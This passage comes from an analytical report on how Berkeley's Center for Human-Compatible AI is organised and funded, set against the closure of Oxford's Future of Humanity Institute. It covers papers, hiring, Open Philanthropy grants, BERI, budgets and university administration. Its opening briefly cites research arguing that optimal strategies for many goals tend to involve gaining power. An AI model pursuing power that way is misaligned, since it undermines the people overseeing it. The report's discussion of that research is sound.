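Some of the papers in the first group are close to the center's founding purpose. Adam Gleave and his co-authors developed a way to measure how much two reward functions (the numerical scores used to rate a machine's performance) differ. Cassidy Laidlaw and Russell studied how a machine can learn more about people's preferences from the choices they make under uncertainty. Alexander Turner and his co-authors argued mathematically that, for a wide range of goals, the best strategy tends to involve gaining power. Other topics in the group include planning, exploration and predicting how unknown systems behave.

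The conferences also gave some of the core work extra prominence. According to the report, organizers chose two of the 25 papers for oral presentations and four as "spotlights", which are shorter but still selective. Both oral presentations were on other topics, but three of the spotlights were in the first group. Reviewers with no particular loyalty to the center evidently thought some of its safety research was good machine learning.

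A paper that argued directly for the center's new model, assistance games, appeared at a workshop, a smaller event attached to the main conference. It compared assistance games with the more common approach, in which a machine first learns a reward function and then maximizes it. The paper won a best paper award at the workshop, but the center's founding idea got less exposure in this case than its work on planning.

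Hiring is perhaps better evidence of recognition, because appointing a professor could commit a university for decades. Stanford, Princeton, MIT, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Southern California and Oregon State have all hired the center's former students or postdocs as professors. Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford and Jaime Fernández Fisac at Princeton began their PhDs before the center opened, so the center can take only part of the credit for them. Still, none of these universities seems to have considered ties to AI safety a serious handicap.

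In October 2022, the center held its first government-funded workshop, with support from the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American academic research. According to Russell's 2023 report, 51 people attended, from fields including programming languages, control theory, philosophy, law and health care. One workshop is small compared with the gifts the center has received, but it suggests that a public agency was willing to treat "provably safe and beneficial AI" as a normal research topic.

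Russell's 2022 report says the center's papers helped make AI safety respectable within mainstream AI. This is plausible, but it is the center's judgment of its own influence, and safety research was also growing at companies and other universities. EECS can also take only some of the credit, because conference reviewers come from the whole field and researchers at an independent institute can submit to the same conferences. The department contributes by rewarding this kind of paper when it grants degrees and promotes professors, so people at the center don't have to choose between its mission and their careers.

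### Does the department's taste distort the research?

One risk of this strategy is that people will study what reviewers like. Judging by their titles, nearly half of the 25 papers had no clear connection to human control of AI. Russell acknowledges in his report that some of the center's work "overlaps with concerns in the broader AI community", such as the fragility of systems trained by trial and error.

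But the list is a poor test of whether the department caused this, because it includes work that would have existed anyway. One ICML paper, on combining several neural networks to make training more stable, came from three co-authors and Pieter Abbeel, who was already known for that kind of research. The wider publication list even includes a paper by three researchers at Arizona State University. The report seems to count much of what the center's faculty and affiliates published, whether or not it was part of the center's program. Showing distortion would require examples of safety projects that students abandoned because no conference would take them, and the center's reports contain none.

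A comparison with the people at the center who are not students is more suggestive, because they have worked on projects that would be difficult to build a computer science PhD around. Andrew Critch, a research scientist there, wrote a broad survey with David Krueger of how AI could threaten humanity's existence. It covered systems that are not superintelligent and drew attention to the neglected risk of many AI systems interacting with one another. Jonathan Stray, a former journalist on the center's staff, co-authored a brief to the US Supreme Court on social media algorithms, which came up in oral argument. Russell wrote a report on the economic future of AI with a member of the center's staff and an Oxford economist.

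This is consistent with the pressure on students to produce publishable papers. The center gets around that pressure by also employing people the department will never have to promote. The drawback is that the people with the least secure jobs do the work that fits the department least. Russell is the exception, since he can write about policy or economics without worrying about whether it will help his career.

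There is also a good argument that mainstream standards help. Reviewers from outside the safety community have no reason to accept its assumptions, so they are more likely to notice a weak experiment or an argument that depends on a special definition. A researcher who writes only for people who already share their concerns can go for years without this kind of criticism. The center chose to face it, and I think the price in lost unconventional work was probably worth paying, though

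 nobody knows how much of that work there would have been.

### Would colleagues defend the center?

At least nine EECS professors appear on the center's roster, five as faculty and four, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt, Nika Haghtalab and Lijie Chen, as affiliates. Ken Goldberg, another affiliate, has a secondary appointment in EECS and chairs a neighboring engineering department, according to the roster. Dragan helped found BAIR and sits on its steering committee. Mark Nitzberg, the center's executive director, also runs strategic outreach for BAIR. Russell, as a former chair, knows how the university makes decisions.

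There is no public evidence that any of these people has ever had to protect the center. In ten years, nobody seems to have tried to close it, move it or freeze its hiring. Administrators may have left it alone because it had powerful supporters, or because they had no complaint about it.

It is also unclear how hard the center's colleagues would fight to keep it. If it closed, affiliates would lose an annual workshop and some useful contacts, but no salary or students. The professors who advise the center's students have a stronger interest, but mainly in the students, whom they could keep advising under another name. They would probably resist interference with their research or students more strongly than the closing of the center.

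The department therefore protects the center mostly indirectly, by securing the jobs of the people who run it. An administrator who wanted to stop their research would have to confront a large department as well as a small center. This is an advantage over an institute whose researchers no department regards as its own, such as the Future of Humanity Institute, which came into conflict with its faculty. But the evidence for this protection comes from employment rules, not from events at Berkeley.

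### A technical lab with an interdisciplinary network

CHAI describes the problems it works on as "deeply interdisciplinary", though this report has so far called it a "technical lab" for convenience. At least 12 of its 30 affiliates work outside computing and engineering, including the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the political scientist John Zysman and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who served on the California Supreme Court. Russell also directs Berkeley's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public, which deals with gene editing and neuroscience as well as AI.

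The center's technical questions also lead into other disciplines. A machine that serves many people has to weigh their preferences against one another, a problem economists and philosophers have long studied. In the spring of 2020, Russell taught a graduate course on the subject with professors of economics and philosophy. The center's researchers also extended a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. He showed that society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities if individuals and society all choose rationally under uncertainty and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. The center's version drops his assumption that people agree on how likely different outcomes are.

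Some of the students have worked outside computer science too. Thomas Krendl Gilbert's PhD was in machine ethics and epistemology, and Vael Gates's was in neuroscience. Gilbert later co-authored an article arguing that people should develop advanced AI democratically.

The Berkeley center therefore differs from an interdisciplinary institute more in who employs its researchers than in what they study, though the difference is one of degree, since the center has contract researchers too. An institute that hired the same philosophers and lawyers itself could study the same questions and be far more exposed to a loss of funding.

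The Regents' policy also shows that an interdisciplinary institute can be secure. Every ORU must cross departmental boundaries, yet it normally has a tenured head and members with posts elsewhere. Berkeley has many units of this general kind, including institutes for transportation, governmental studies and neuroscience. If the explanation for the center's survival is right, it should apply to them about as well as to a computer science lab. Being technical would then matter mainly because it gives the center access to a department with many students, well-regarded conferences and employers eager to hire its graduates.

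## Gifts, grants and an outside charity: how the center is paid for

Berkeley pays Russell's salary, and his department can find teaching work for his students, but the center needs donors to pay for postdocs, engineers and a workshop for 250 people. Almost all the donated money on public record has come from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which mainly directs the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its two five-year grants to the center run from August 2016 to about January 2026, which covers nearly all of the center's existence.

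### Why Open Philanthropy paid for a center

Russell already had money for his own research group in 2016. Open Philanthropy listed about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, and about $280,000 from DARPA, the US defense department's research agency. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that also paid for a research centre at Cambridge, was giving him about $1.5 million over ten years. Russell had already committed most of this money or soon would, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a new center without much more.

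He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for an "Expedition" grant, worth roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. The decision was months away and the competition was stiff. Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else who might soon offer a large sum, so it set the size of its grant without waiting. The application probably failed, since Russell described the workshop that the foundation supported in October 2022 as the center's first with government funding.

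The funder had talked with Russell several times about supporting his work, and when it made AI risk a major priority for 2016, they began discussing a center. Its staff had been studying how philanthropists build new academic fields, and had the impression that those who succeed very often pay for new academic centers. They expected a center at Berkeley to attract researchers who were curious about AI safety but had nowhere obvious to learn about it, and to let people already committed to the subject spend more time on it. A long commitment would also make it easier for Russell to recruit.

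Open Philanthropy supported the center partly because of its form. It wanted a base for the subject at a major university under a senior, mainstream professor, which comes close to describing a professor-led lab. Its money is hard to treat as a separate explanation of the center's survival, because the form helped to attract it. But Open Philanthropy also supported the Oxford institute, so it did not insist on a professor-led lab.

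Open Philanthropy gave the university $5,555,550 over five years to launch the center and another $200,000 over two years for students and postdocs. Longterm Wiki dates the smaller grant to November 2019 in *Press Shop — Support for Human Compatible*, its entry on a separate $17,000 that Open Philanthropy paid a publicity firm to promote Russell's book. The renewal was for $11,955,246 over five years. *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, a record kept by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, dates it to January 2021, about seven months before the first grant's term ended. Open Philanthropy explained the renewal much more briefly than the launch, writing only that more money over several years would let the center expand its research and student training.

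The funder increased the renewal in April 2024. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* lists Open Philanthropy's support as just over $17.1 million by June 2022. If that total covers the same three grants, the renewal then stood at about $11.4 million, and the funder later added more than $500,000. The increase is small for a renewal of this size, but it shows that the funder was still adding money three years into the term.

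### The other donors

The other gifts on record are much smaller. According to the EA Forum, by June 2022 the center had received nearly $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which pays for work on humanity's long-term survival, and over $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, a set of grant-making funds for the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), a list of one fund's grants, includes $48,000 for the center to hire research engineers.

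Members of the public give little. In *Spring Donations* (2021), CHAI thanked Founders Pledge for $2,330 and other online donors for $17,746. These gifts together might support one PhD student for three months.

| Donor | Who received the money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | The university, for the center | $17,710,796 | Three grants, 2016 to 2021 |
| Open Philanthropy | The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), mostly for work with the center | $1,858,890 | Four grants from 2017 |
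| Survival and Flourishing Fund | The center | Nearly $780,000 | To June 2022 |
| Effective Altruism Funds | The center | Over $120,000 | To June 2022 |
| Founders Pledge and online donors | The center | $20,076 | Spring 2021 |
| Leverhulme Trust, Future of Life Institute, DARPA | Russell's own research | About $2.1 million | Awarded before the launch |

On these figures, Open Philanthropy supplied about 95% of the money raised since the launch, or 87% if Russell's earlier funding counts as the center's. The true share may be lower. The list of large donors comes from an effective altruism site that covers only funders close to the movement, so it would miss a wealthy individual who gave quietly. Russell wrote in 2023 of "independent donors" in the plural, and CITRIS, a sponsor, has not published what it contributes. But a hidden donor would have to have given about $7 million to bring the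 share below two-thirds.

Grant databases can also make the center look richer than it is, because they list grants to individual Berkeley professors under the university's name. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* records $1,111,000 over three years for students of Jacob Steinhardt, who is only an affiliate of the center. This is easy to mistake for one year's share ($1,111,110) of the center's first grant. In February 2025 the funder gave $775,000 to Anca Dragan's own group, the InterACT Laboratory, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*. Some of her students are probably also the center's, but the gift went to her lab. Counting these two grants would overstate the funder's direct support for the center by about a tenth.

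### A forecast about the center's spending

Russell estimated in 2016 that the center, if fully funded, could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy gave him much less, an average of $1.1 million a year. It also forecast a 50% chance that the center would be spending at least $2 million a year within two years and would have a reasonably good reputation in the field, in the view of at least one of the funder's technical advisers.

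Both parts had to come true, so the funder must have thought each part at least as likely as the pair. If it gave the reputation an 80% chance, for example, and treated the two parts as independent, it gave the spending target about 63%.

The funder does not seem to have published the result, which was due in August 2018. The part about reputation probably came true. Daniel Dewey, who handled several of the funder's grants in this area, saw some evidence that the center was helping the technical field grow, according to Founders Pledge. Its account relied on suggestions the funder's staff made to donors in 2017.

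The spending part of the forecast probably did not come true. If in its second year the center spent a fifth of its main grant, all of a $403,890 grant that BERI received to help it, a tenth of the Leverhulme money and a third of the awards from DARPA and the Future of Life Institute, it spent about $1.9 million. That estimate is generous, because it counts Russell's own research money as the center's. The center reportedly spent less in later years, about $1.65 million in 2020 and $1.25 million in 2021, when the pandemic kept it well below its plans, and it meant to spend about $1.75 million in 2022. For the forecast to have come true, the center would have had to shrink after 2018, and nothing on record suggests that it did.

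One missed forecast made at 50% confidence doesn't show that the forecaster was bad. The spending figures are more interesting as evidence of how the center grew. In 2016 Russell hoped for a center with a $7 million budget, but five years later it planned to spend a quarter of that. Lack of money was not the immediate reason, because the center reportedly held about $11 million in cash and pledges by the end of 2021. It may have had trouble finding enough good people, or Russell may have preferred to keep a large reserve.

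### Gifts, sponsored grants and overhead

A university accepts outside money mainly as gifts or sponsored grants. A donor gives a gift for a named purpose, and the university promises to spend it on that purpose but does not owe the donor particular results. A sponsored grant comes with an agreement that usually sets a budget, an end date and a schedule of reports, and the university may have to return unspent money. The university also charges overhead on sponsored grants to pay for things such as buildings, libraries and accountants. American research universities negotiate their overhead rate for federal grants with the government, and at large universities it is often more than 50 percent of most direct costs, such as salaries and travel. Universities usually take a much smaller share of gifts.

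If a university charged 60% overhead on a sponsored grant's direct costs and took 5% of a gift (illustrative rates, not Berkeley's), researchers would have $950,000 to spend from a $1 million gift. They would have $625,000 from a $1 million sponsored grant that included overhead, because $625,000 plus 60% of itself is $1 million. For the center's 2021 grant, the difference would be nearly $780,000 a year, enough to fund nine or ten PhD students at $80,000 each. Private foundations often refuse to pay the full federal rate, which shrinks the gap. At 10% overhead, the center would have only about $100,000 a year less from a sponsored grant than from a gift.

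The center's money is probably of the more flexible kind. Russell called its support "gifts", and Open Philanthropy used the same word for its 2025 payment to Dragan's lab. Open Philanthropy usually calls its payments "grants", but foundations use that word for both kinds of money, so it doesn't show how Berkeley classifies them. Gifts would let Russell pay a student whose thesis has changed direction, or hire a political scientist, without asking a sponsor to approve a new budget. The money could also last longer, because an unspent gift can usually stay in the university's accounts after the period for which the donor intended it.

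The center's flexible money still belongs to the university. According to CHAI's *Donate* page, donors should make checks payable to the UC Berkeley Foundation and write the center's name on the memo line. Because the center is not a separate legal entity, it could not simply take its reserve to another university if it had a dispute with Berkeley. Gifts are also subject to the university's hiring and purchasing rules, which BERI helps the center avoid.

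### What BERI does that the university finds difficult

BERI is a charity outside the university, so it can hire whom it likes on whatever terms it can agree. At a large public university, someone who wants a web developer for six weeks may have to write a job description, fit the job into a pay scale and advertise it, or take the contract through a purchasing office. Either process can take longer than the work. BERI can sign a contract and pay the developer directly.

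In July 2017, Open Philanthropy gave BERI $403,890 to hire contractors and part-time employees for the center, possibly including research engineers, software developers and illustrators, according to *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*. BERI had already helped the center with web development and organizing events. Part of the grant paid BERI's own core staff. Open Philanthropy's impression was that universities often find it hard to spend money flexibly on this kind of support.

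In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave BERI $250,000 to hire machine-learning engineers for the center, after professors and students had convinced the funder that more engineering support would speed up their research. A later grant of $705,000 paid for one year of support for machine-learning researchers on BERI's payroll and two years of support for the center. Open Philanthropy made another grant to BERI in February 2022, not shown in the table above, and then announced $500,000 over two years for the stipends, software and computing of the center's interns.

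A second employer is useful for paying interns, for example. An intern may come from another country, stay for a few months, and have no other connection with the university. BERI can pay that person a stipend, so Berkeley does not have to create a job for them. The center has recruited some of its PhD students from among its interns, so it could lose recruits if interns were paid late.

Under this arrangement, engineers work for a charity on one- or two-year grants, with even less job security than a postdoc, and the center has had trouble keeping them. The arrangement also makes the center depend on two organizations that rely on the same donor. If Open Philanthropy had stopped its AI grants in 2020, the center would have lost its main grant and much of the help it got through BERI at about the same time.

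BERI probably explains little of the difference between Berkeley and Oxford, because both had access to it. In *Mission*, BERI listed the Berkeley center, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk among the groups it worked with. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it $70,000 to take more research groups into its university program in 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — University Collaboration Program* describes the program's help as "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels". Open Philanthropy has also paid BERI to support Dragan's lab, an AI governance group at Oxford, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT. The problem BERI solves is evidently common to universities, whether a professor or an institute director leads the group.

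### How many students the grants could carry

A grant that supports a PhD student normally covers tuition and fees, health insurance and some conference travel as well as the student's pay. In American computer science, the total is commonly between $60,000 and $100,000 a year. The table uses three round figures from that range. These are assumptions, not Berkeley's rates, and they exclude overhead.

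| Yearly cost of one student | 2016 grant ($1.1 million a year) | 2021 grant ($2.4 million a year) | Russell's full budget ($7 million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 18 students | 39 students | 116 students |
| $80,000 | 13 students | 29 students | 87 students |
| $100,000 | 11 students | 23 students | 70 students |

The 2021 grant could have supported the center's roughly 25 students at all but the highest cost per student, if the center had spent it on nothing else. But the center also pays for staff, postdocs and a workshop. Founders Pledge put the workshop's cost at about $1,000 per attendee, so hosting 250 people would cost at least $250,000 at today's prices.

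The 2026 roster lists 20 PhD students, 13 researchers and fellows, and 3 staff. If a student costs $80,000 a year and everyone else $120,000, including benefits, a center of that size would spend $1.6 million on students, $1.92 million on the other 16 people and $250,000 on the workshop, for a total of about $3.8 million a year. The 2021 grant would cover a little over 60% of that. The rest would have to come from fellowships, teaching jobs, BERI and the professors' own grants.

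The center seems to have relied heavily on the department, outside fellowships and other professors' grants to pay for its students. In 2020 it had about 25 PhD students and 5 staff, and reportedly spent $1.65 million. At $80,000 each, the students alone would have cost $2 million. If the staff cost $600,000, the center could have paid for at most 13 students, even with no postdocs. Founders Pledge's statement that the center was "funding and training" 25 to 30 students in 2020–21 therefore cannot mean that it paid for all of them, and other sources must have paid for many.

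An institute without a PhD program gets much less for the same money. At $120,000 a person, $1.65 million would pay for 13 or 14 contract researchers and no office staff. This comparison somewhat overstates the lab's advantage, because students spend part of their time on courses and teaching and are still learning how to do research. Even so, this is probably the strongest financial argument for the Berkeley arrangement. The university pays part of the bill, so a donor's dollar goes further and the center has less to raise each year.

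### One funder's decision

The center exists largely because of Open Philanthropy. Russell might eventually have found another donor, but by the funder's account no other donor was in sight and he had no plan to launch without one. Without a donor, he would have kept working on the problem with a few students under his own name, as he had before 2016.

By 2021, the renewal decision was about how large the center would be. Without the renewal, the center would still have had whatever remained of its first grant, up to nearly a million dollars a year from smaller donors, and the professors and students paid from other sources. It would probably have let its contract researchers go and kept a modest version of the workshop. It is impossible to say whether Russell would have thought the name worth keeping. The other professors had their own labs to fall back on, and BERI could have kept a website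 and a mailing list going for very little money.

A center with five years of money in hand will usually last for five years, whatever its form. The Berkeley center has had two such periods, and the second started before the first ended. Its record up to January 2026 is therefore consistent with the view that it lasted because a rich foundation paid for it, and that the employment rules and the department hardly mattered. An institute whose ten researchers all had fixed-term contracts would also have survived those years if it had raised enough money to pay them and kept its university's consent.

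The reserve supports the same explanation. With $11 million and an annual budget of $1.75 million, a center can run for more than six years without a new donor, even if it has no tenured or teaching jobs. But the two explanations overlap here too. The reserve is large partly because the budget is small, which is partly because the university pays Russell's salary and others pay many of the students.

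We can't tell how much of the center's survival is due to Open Philanthropy's money and how much to its organizational form until it has run for some years without that money. If the center has stopped receiving it, it did so only in 2026.

### After January 2026

The second grant's five years ended around January 2026. There seems to be no public record of a third grant to the center, a formal extension, or another donor taking over. The first renewal came seven months early, so a second one on the same pattern would have been announced in about the middle of 2025. Foundations do not publish every grant, and some appear in their databases many months late, so the lack of a record is only weak evidence that the money has stopped.

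The center may not have needed a new grant by then. It reportedly had $11 million at the end of 2021, and the table shows how long that would have lasted at different rates of spending, with no further income or interest.

| Yearly spending from January 2022 | Money runs out |
|---|---|
| $1.75 million (the plan for 2022) | April 2028 |
| $2.4 million (the grant's yearly average) | August 2026 |
| $3 million | September 2025 |

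The April 2024 addition would make each date two to four months later. If the center stayed near its 2022 budget, it could have paid for the June 2026 workshop and had money left over. If it grew to spend what the grant allowed, it would have nearly used up its reserve in autumn 2026 and would need another donor to keep all its contract staff. The sharp rise in public attention to AI after 2022 may well have brought in donors too, though the center has not reported any.

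The center's hiring gives a hint about its finances. Research fellows stay for at most three years, so if the September 2026 roster is up to date, all seven fellows on it arrived after September 2023. A center that expected to run out of money in early 2026 would have had little reason to offer two-year posts in 2024 or 2025. But the roster includes people who have left, and it doesn't show how many fellows arrived in the last year. The number of staff fell from five in 2020 to three, which could mean that the center cut spending or that BERI now employs people the center used to employ.

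Open Philanthropy's 2025 gift to Dragan's lab is perhaps the best evidence of what the funder wants from Berkeley now. It was still willing to pay for AI safety research there, but this time it funded a single professor directly and also supported her lab through BERI. It had done much the same for Steinhardt in 2019, while the center's first grant was still running, so a gift to one lab need not mean that the funder is moving away from the center. If it did come to prefer individual labs, the center would have to find another funder for its fellows, staff and annual workshop.

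## Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute: money without a secure place in the university

In 2018, Open Philanthropy gave Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute £13.3 million in a single grant, about as much at that year's exchange rates as the Berkeley center has received from the same funder since it opened. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the final report Anders Sandberg (2024) wrote after 18 years there, says the institute never managed to spend a large part of the grant. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024, but a shortage of money did not cause the closure. It is the main evidence for the fourth premise, that institutes fail because they lack permanent posts and a department's protection.

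The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 and directed it until it closed. That year James Martin, an information-technology entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million, and a small part of the gift paid for Bostrom and a few researchers for three years. They first studied the ethics of human enhancement, the use of drugs and other technology to improve people's abilities. Around 2010 they turned to artificial intelligence and to catastrophes that could end humanity. Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014), about machines far more capable than people, made the institute famous and attracted donors. Just before the pandemic the institute had about 40 staff.

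The institute lasted nearly 19 years, and the Berkeley center would have to continue until 2035 to match it. When the Oxford institute was the age the Berkeley center is now, it was growing quickly, and an observer in 2015 might have cited it as proof that contract researchers can sustain a center. Although the institute is the main example for the fourth premise, its lifespan is only just consistent with the strict version, that no institute can last for decades on contract staff.

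### A part of the philosophy faculty

The institute was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which processed its appointments and grants and whose members sat on its hiring panels. Oxford's online repository lists Sandberg, who wrote *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), under the Philosophy Faculty, although his doctorate is in computational neuroscience. In its early years the institute also had the support of the Oxford Martin School, an interdisciplinary body funded by Martin's gift, and shared offices with a center for practical ethics.

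The institute's researchers had renewable contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg defends the practice. He argues that because Oxford makes it nearly impossible to dismiss anyone, the institute could take a chance on unusual candidates only by using short contracts. It offered to keep perhaps 30% of the people it hired. A few stayed for most of its life, including Sandberg and the philosopher Toby Ord. Nobody had to teach. Bostrom was a professor, but it is unclear whether his post could have outlasted the institute.

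Both centers had a host department, and neither could hire people or accept gifts without its university. EECS hired the Berkeley center's professors as its own, but most of the Oxford researchers belonged to the philosophy faculty only for administrative purposes. The faculty had not hired them to teach philosophy, and it could let all their contracts end.

### From the hiring freeze to the closure

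Almost all the public evidence about the closure comes from the institute's side. Sandberg warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. For *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough sent Oxford detailed questions and received only the statement it had already issued. Most of the people he quotes had worked at the institute, and the magazine that published his article receives money from Open Philanthropy. Bostrom hosts a longer version, *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), on his website. But Ough reports strong criticism of Bostrom, which makes his account the most balanced one available.

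| Date | Event | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A new chair takes over the philosophy faculty, and relations get worse | Several former staff, to Ough; the chair declined to comment |
| Late 2020 | Freeze on hiring and fundraising | The institute and its former staff |
| 2021 | The AI governance team leaves Oxford | Sandberg |
| August 2021 | Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the program for young researchers, resigns | Ough, who read his letter |
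| June 2022 | Staff numbers are back to their 2017 level | Ough |
| January 2023 | Bostrom publishes an offensive email he wrote in 1996, with an apology, and the university suspends him | Ough |
| August 2023 | The university's investigation ends in Bostrom's favor | Ough, quoting a university representative |
| Late 2023 | The faculty decides not to renew the remaining contracts | The institute |
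| March 2024 | A university IT worker tells a researcher that the institute is closing | The researcher, to Ough |
| April 16, 2024 | The institute closes | The institute; Oxford also confirmed the closure |

The closing statement on the Future of Humanity Institute's website attributes the freeze to the faculty, while Ough attributes it to the university. Oxford's statement says that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and decided to close the institute as a result. It doesn't mention a freeze, or say who made the decision or what was wrong with the existing structure.

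The 2020 hiring freeze was not necessarily hostile, since many universities stopped hiring that year because of the pandemic. But the pandemic doesn't easily explain the ban on fundraising, or why the restrictions lasted for years. Former staff told Ough they believed the measures were meant to throttle their work. They were inferring the faculty's motives, because nobody has published the instructions behind the freeze.

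### Money the institute could not spend

Most of the institute's income came late. The table lists the larger sums that Sandberg reports.

| Source | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School | £1.3 million | 2006–2012 |
| Oxford Martin School, for research on future technology | £1.2 million | 2012–2014 |
| Amlin, an insurance company | £0.9 million | 2013–2016 |
| Private donors | £760,000 | Before 2016 |
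| Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million | 2015 |
| European Research Council | €2 million | After 2014 |
| Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million | 2017 |
| Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million | 2018 |

In the early years the director had only three salaried researchers besides himself, and they often took on less relevant work to bring in money. Amlin, for example, paid for a study of whether insurers take on shared risks by all using the same models of natural disasters. The 2018 grant ended this shortage of money. It was the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history, but Sandberg says the faculty lacked the administrative capacity to hire quickly enough, and then the freezes began.

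The researcher Jan Kulveit had a similar problem with a COVID-19 forecasting project he led during the first wave. He wanted to extend it to the whole world before a second wave, and a philanthropic donor offered to pay. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers. The project did not expand, even though BERI, which also worked with the institute, exists to help with such hiring.

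The Berkeley center and the institute relied on the same foundation in their later years, so funding does not explain why the center lasted longer. The foundation's money may be necessary for a center of either kind, but the Oxford case shows that it isn't enough. The case also suggests a risk at Berkeley, where the center's reserve belongs to the university. An administrator who blocked the center's hiring could leave much of that money unspent too.

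### What permanent posts and more students would have changed

The freeze was so damaging because contracts lasted only two or three years, and without renewals all of them would have run out within three years. The institute lasted longer than that after the freeze began, so some researchers must have received extensions. This fits Ough's report that staff sometimes negotiated exceptions.

The same freeze at Berkeley would have much the same effect as a loss of grants. The center would gradually lose its contract researchers and staff, but the professors and their students would remain, so it could recover when the freeze ended.

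The record therefore supports the fourth premise's point about contracts, though in a different way from the example of a year without grants. At Oxford the money was available, but the researchers' jobs depended on a faculty that did not want to keep renewing them. If the researchers had held permanent posts, Oxford could still have closed the institute, but it would have had to find them other work or go through the trouble and expense of removing them.

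However, the institute could not have offered many permanent posts without changing how it hired. It would have had to give up the short trial periods that Sandberg considers essential, or persuade the faculty to commit for decades to people studying the colonization of space. Bostrom told Ough that the faculty expected to replace a retiring teacher of ancient philosophy with another one, while he wanted to change research topics as the world changed. The institute's insecurity resulted partly from that flexibility.

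The evidence about PhD students is weaker. The institute launched a scholarship scheme for them in 2018, with scholars in subjects as varied as law, zoology and clinical medicine. Like the Berkeley center, it could fund students but not admit them. But its scholars were spread across the university, whereas the Berkeley center's professors mostly supervise students in their own department. An Oxford zoology student could finish a thesis even if the institute closed, and no department seems to have defended the institute on its students' behalf.

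Supervising more philosophy students would have given the faculty a practical reason to keep some of the institute's researchers, and teaching undergraduates might have done the same. The institute never tried either on a large scale, so its closure can't show how much protection students provide, only that paying for other departments' students wasn't enough to save it.

### Why philosophy was a difficult home

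By its later years, the Oxford institute's non-philosophers, including engineers, mathematicians and specialists in infectious disease, far outnumbered its philosophers. Ough writes that the institute had become larger than the philosophy faculty, which seems doubtful because that faculty is one of the largest in the world. But the institute was large enough to be a major burden on the faculty's administrators.

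Sandberg says it was nearly impossible for the institute to appoint senior people whose subject belonged to another faculty, and that university rules sometimes blocked candidates without a conventional academic career. The institute and the faculty also judged research differently. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that philosophers valued highly cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". At Berkeley, a computer scientist's NeurIPS paper satisfies both the center and the department.

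The institute's leaders discussed moving to the Faculty of Physics, apparently because they thought a different home might help, but the move never happened. Staff suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotaging it, but they gave Ough no proof. Physics would also have been a poor fit for most of them, as would any single department, because no one department can easily judge most of the work of an institute that recruits from ten disciplines.

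Other evidence suggests that the faculty was not opposed to all research of this kind. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which also studied large questions about the future but in a more conventional academic style, outlived the Future of Humanity Institute. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced the Human-Centered AI Lab, inside the philosophy faculty, to study how AI might help people flourish. Its staff were new, and Ough observes that it paid far more attention to classical philosophy. The faculty is therefore more likely to have objected to the Future of Humanity Institute's methods and people than to its subjects, though it may simply have wanted to be rid of a difficult institute.

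### SIM cards and 308 emails

The institute's and the faculty's accounts agree most closely on their administrative problems. The institute's staff complained that Oxford was slow. After the funder and the university had both approved a small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into the institute's account, so one of the institute's administrators invented a unit called "the Oxford" for the work of reading and writing that many. The faculty complained that researchers traveled without risk assessments and used Gmail instead of the university's system. Someone once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty had to pay the monthly charges.

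None of these offenses is serious, but the institute repeated them for years. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In his final report, Sandberg similarly admits that the institute invested too little in university politics and several times badly misjudged how other parts of Oxford would receive its messages. His admission is especially credible because he is criticizing his own side.

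No comparable quarrel at Berkeley has become public, and the center has help from EECS's administrators and from BERI. Its professors teach and sit on committees with their colleagues, so they have regular opportunities to settle disputes before these become formal. By every account Ough collected, Bostrom spent little time on relations with the faculty. He protected his own thinking time as carefully as his researchers'.

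A break with the university was also much more dangerous for the Oxford institute than it would be for a professor-led lab. A tenured professor who neglects paperwork may annoy the department's administrators for thirty years and still have a lab. But an institute whose staff all need new contracts every two or three years must keep its host's goodwill the whole time. The Oxford institute managed this for about fifteen years, so contract staffing doesn't make a break inevitable.

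### Competing accounts of the closure

The institute's former leaders blame bureaucracy. Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation". Bostrom called it "death by bureaucracy" and cited growing pressure to conform, in a statement to the Guardian that the Oxford Times also printed. Their account describes the last years well but does not explain why the faculty became more hostile. Some people Ough interviewed suspected jealousy or personal grudges. They may be right, but none offered more than an impression.

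Oxford's explanation is known mainly through Bostrom, who told Ough that the university said it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. Oxford has not contradicted him. Sandberg's report partly supports this by attributing the unspent grant to the faculty's limited capacity. The two sides may agree that the arrangement was more work than the faculty could handle and disagree about whose fault that was. Still, an institute with millions of pounds could presumably have paid for more administrators if the university had let it. Tanya Singh, who ran much of the institute's administration, left in 2022, and the faculty sent a part-time replacement.

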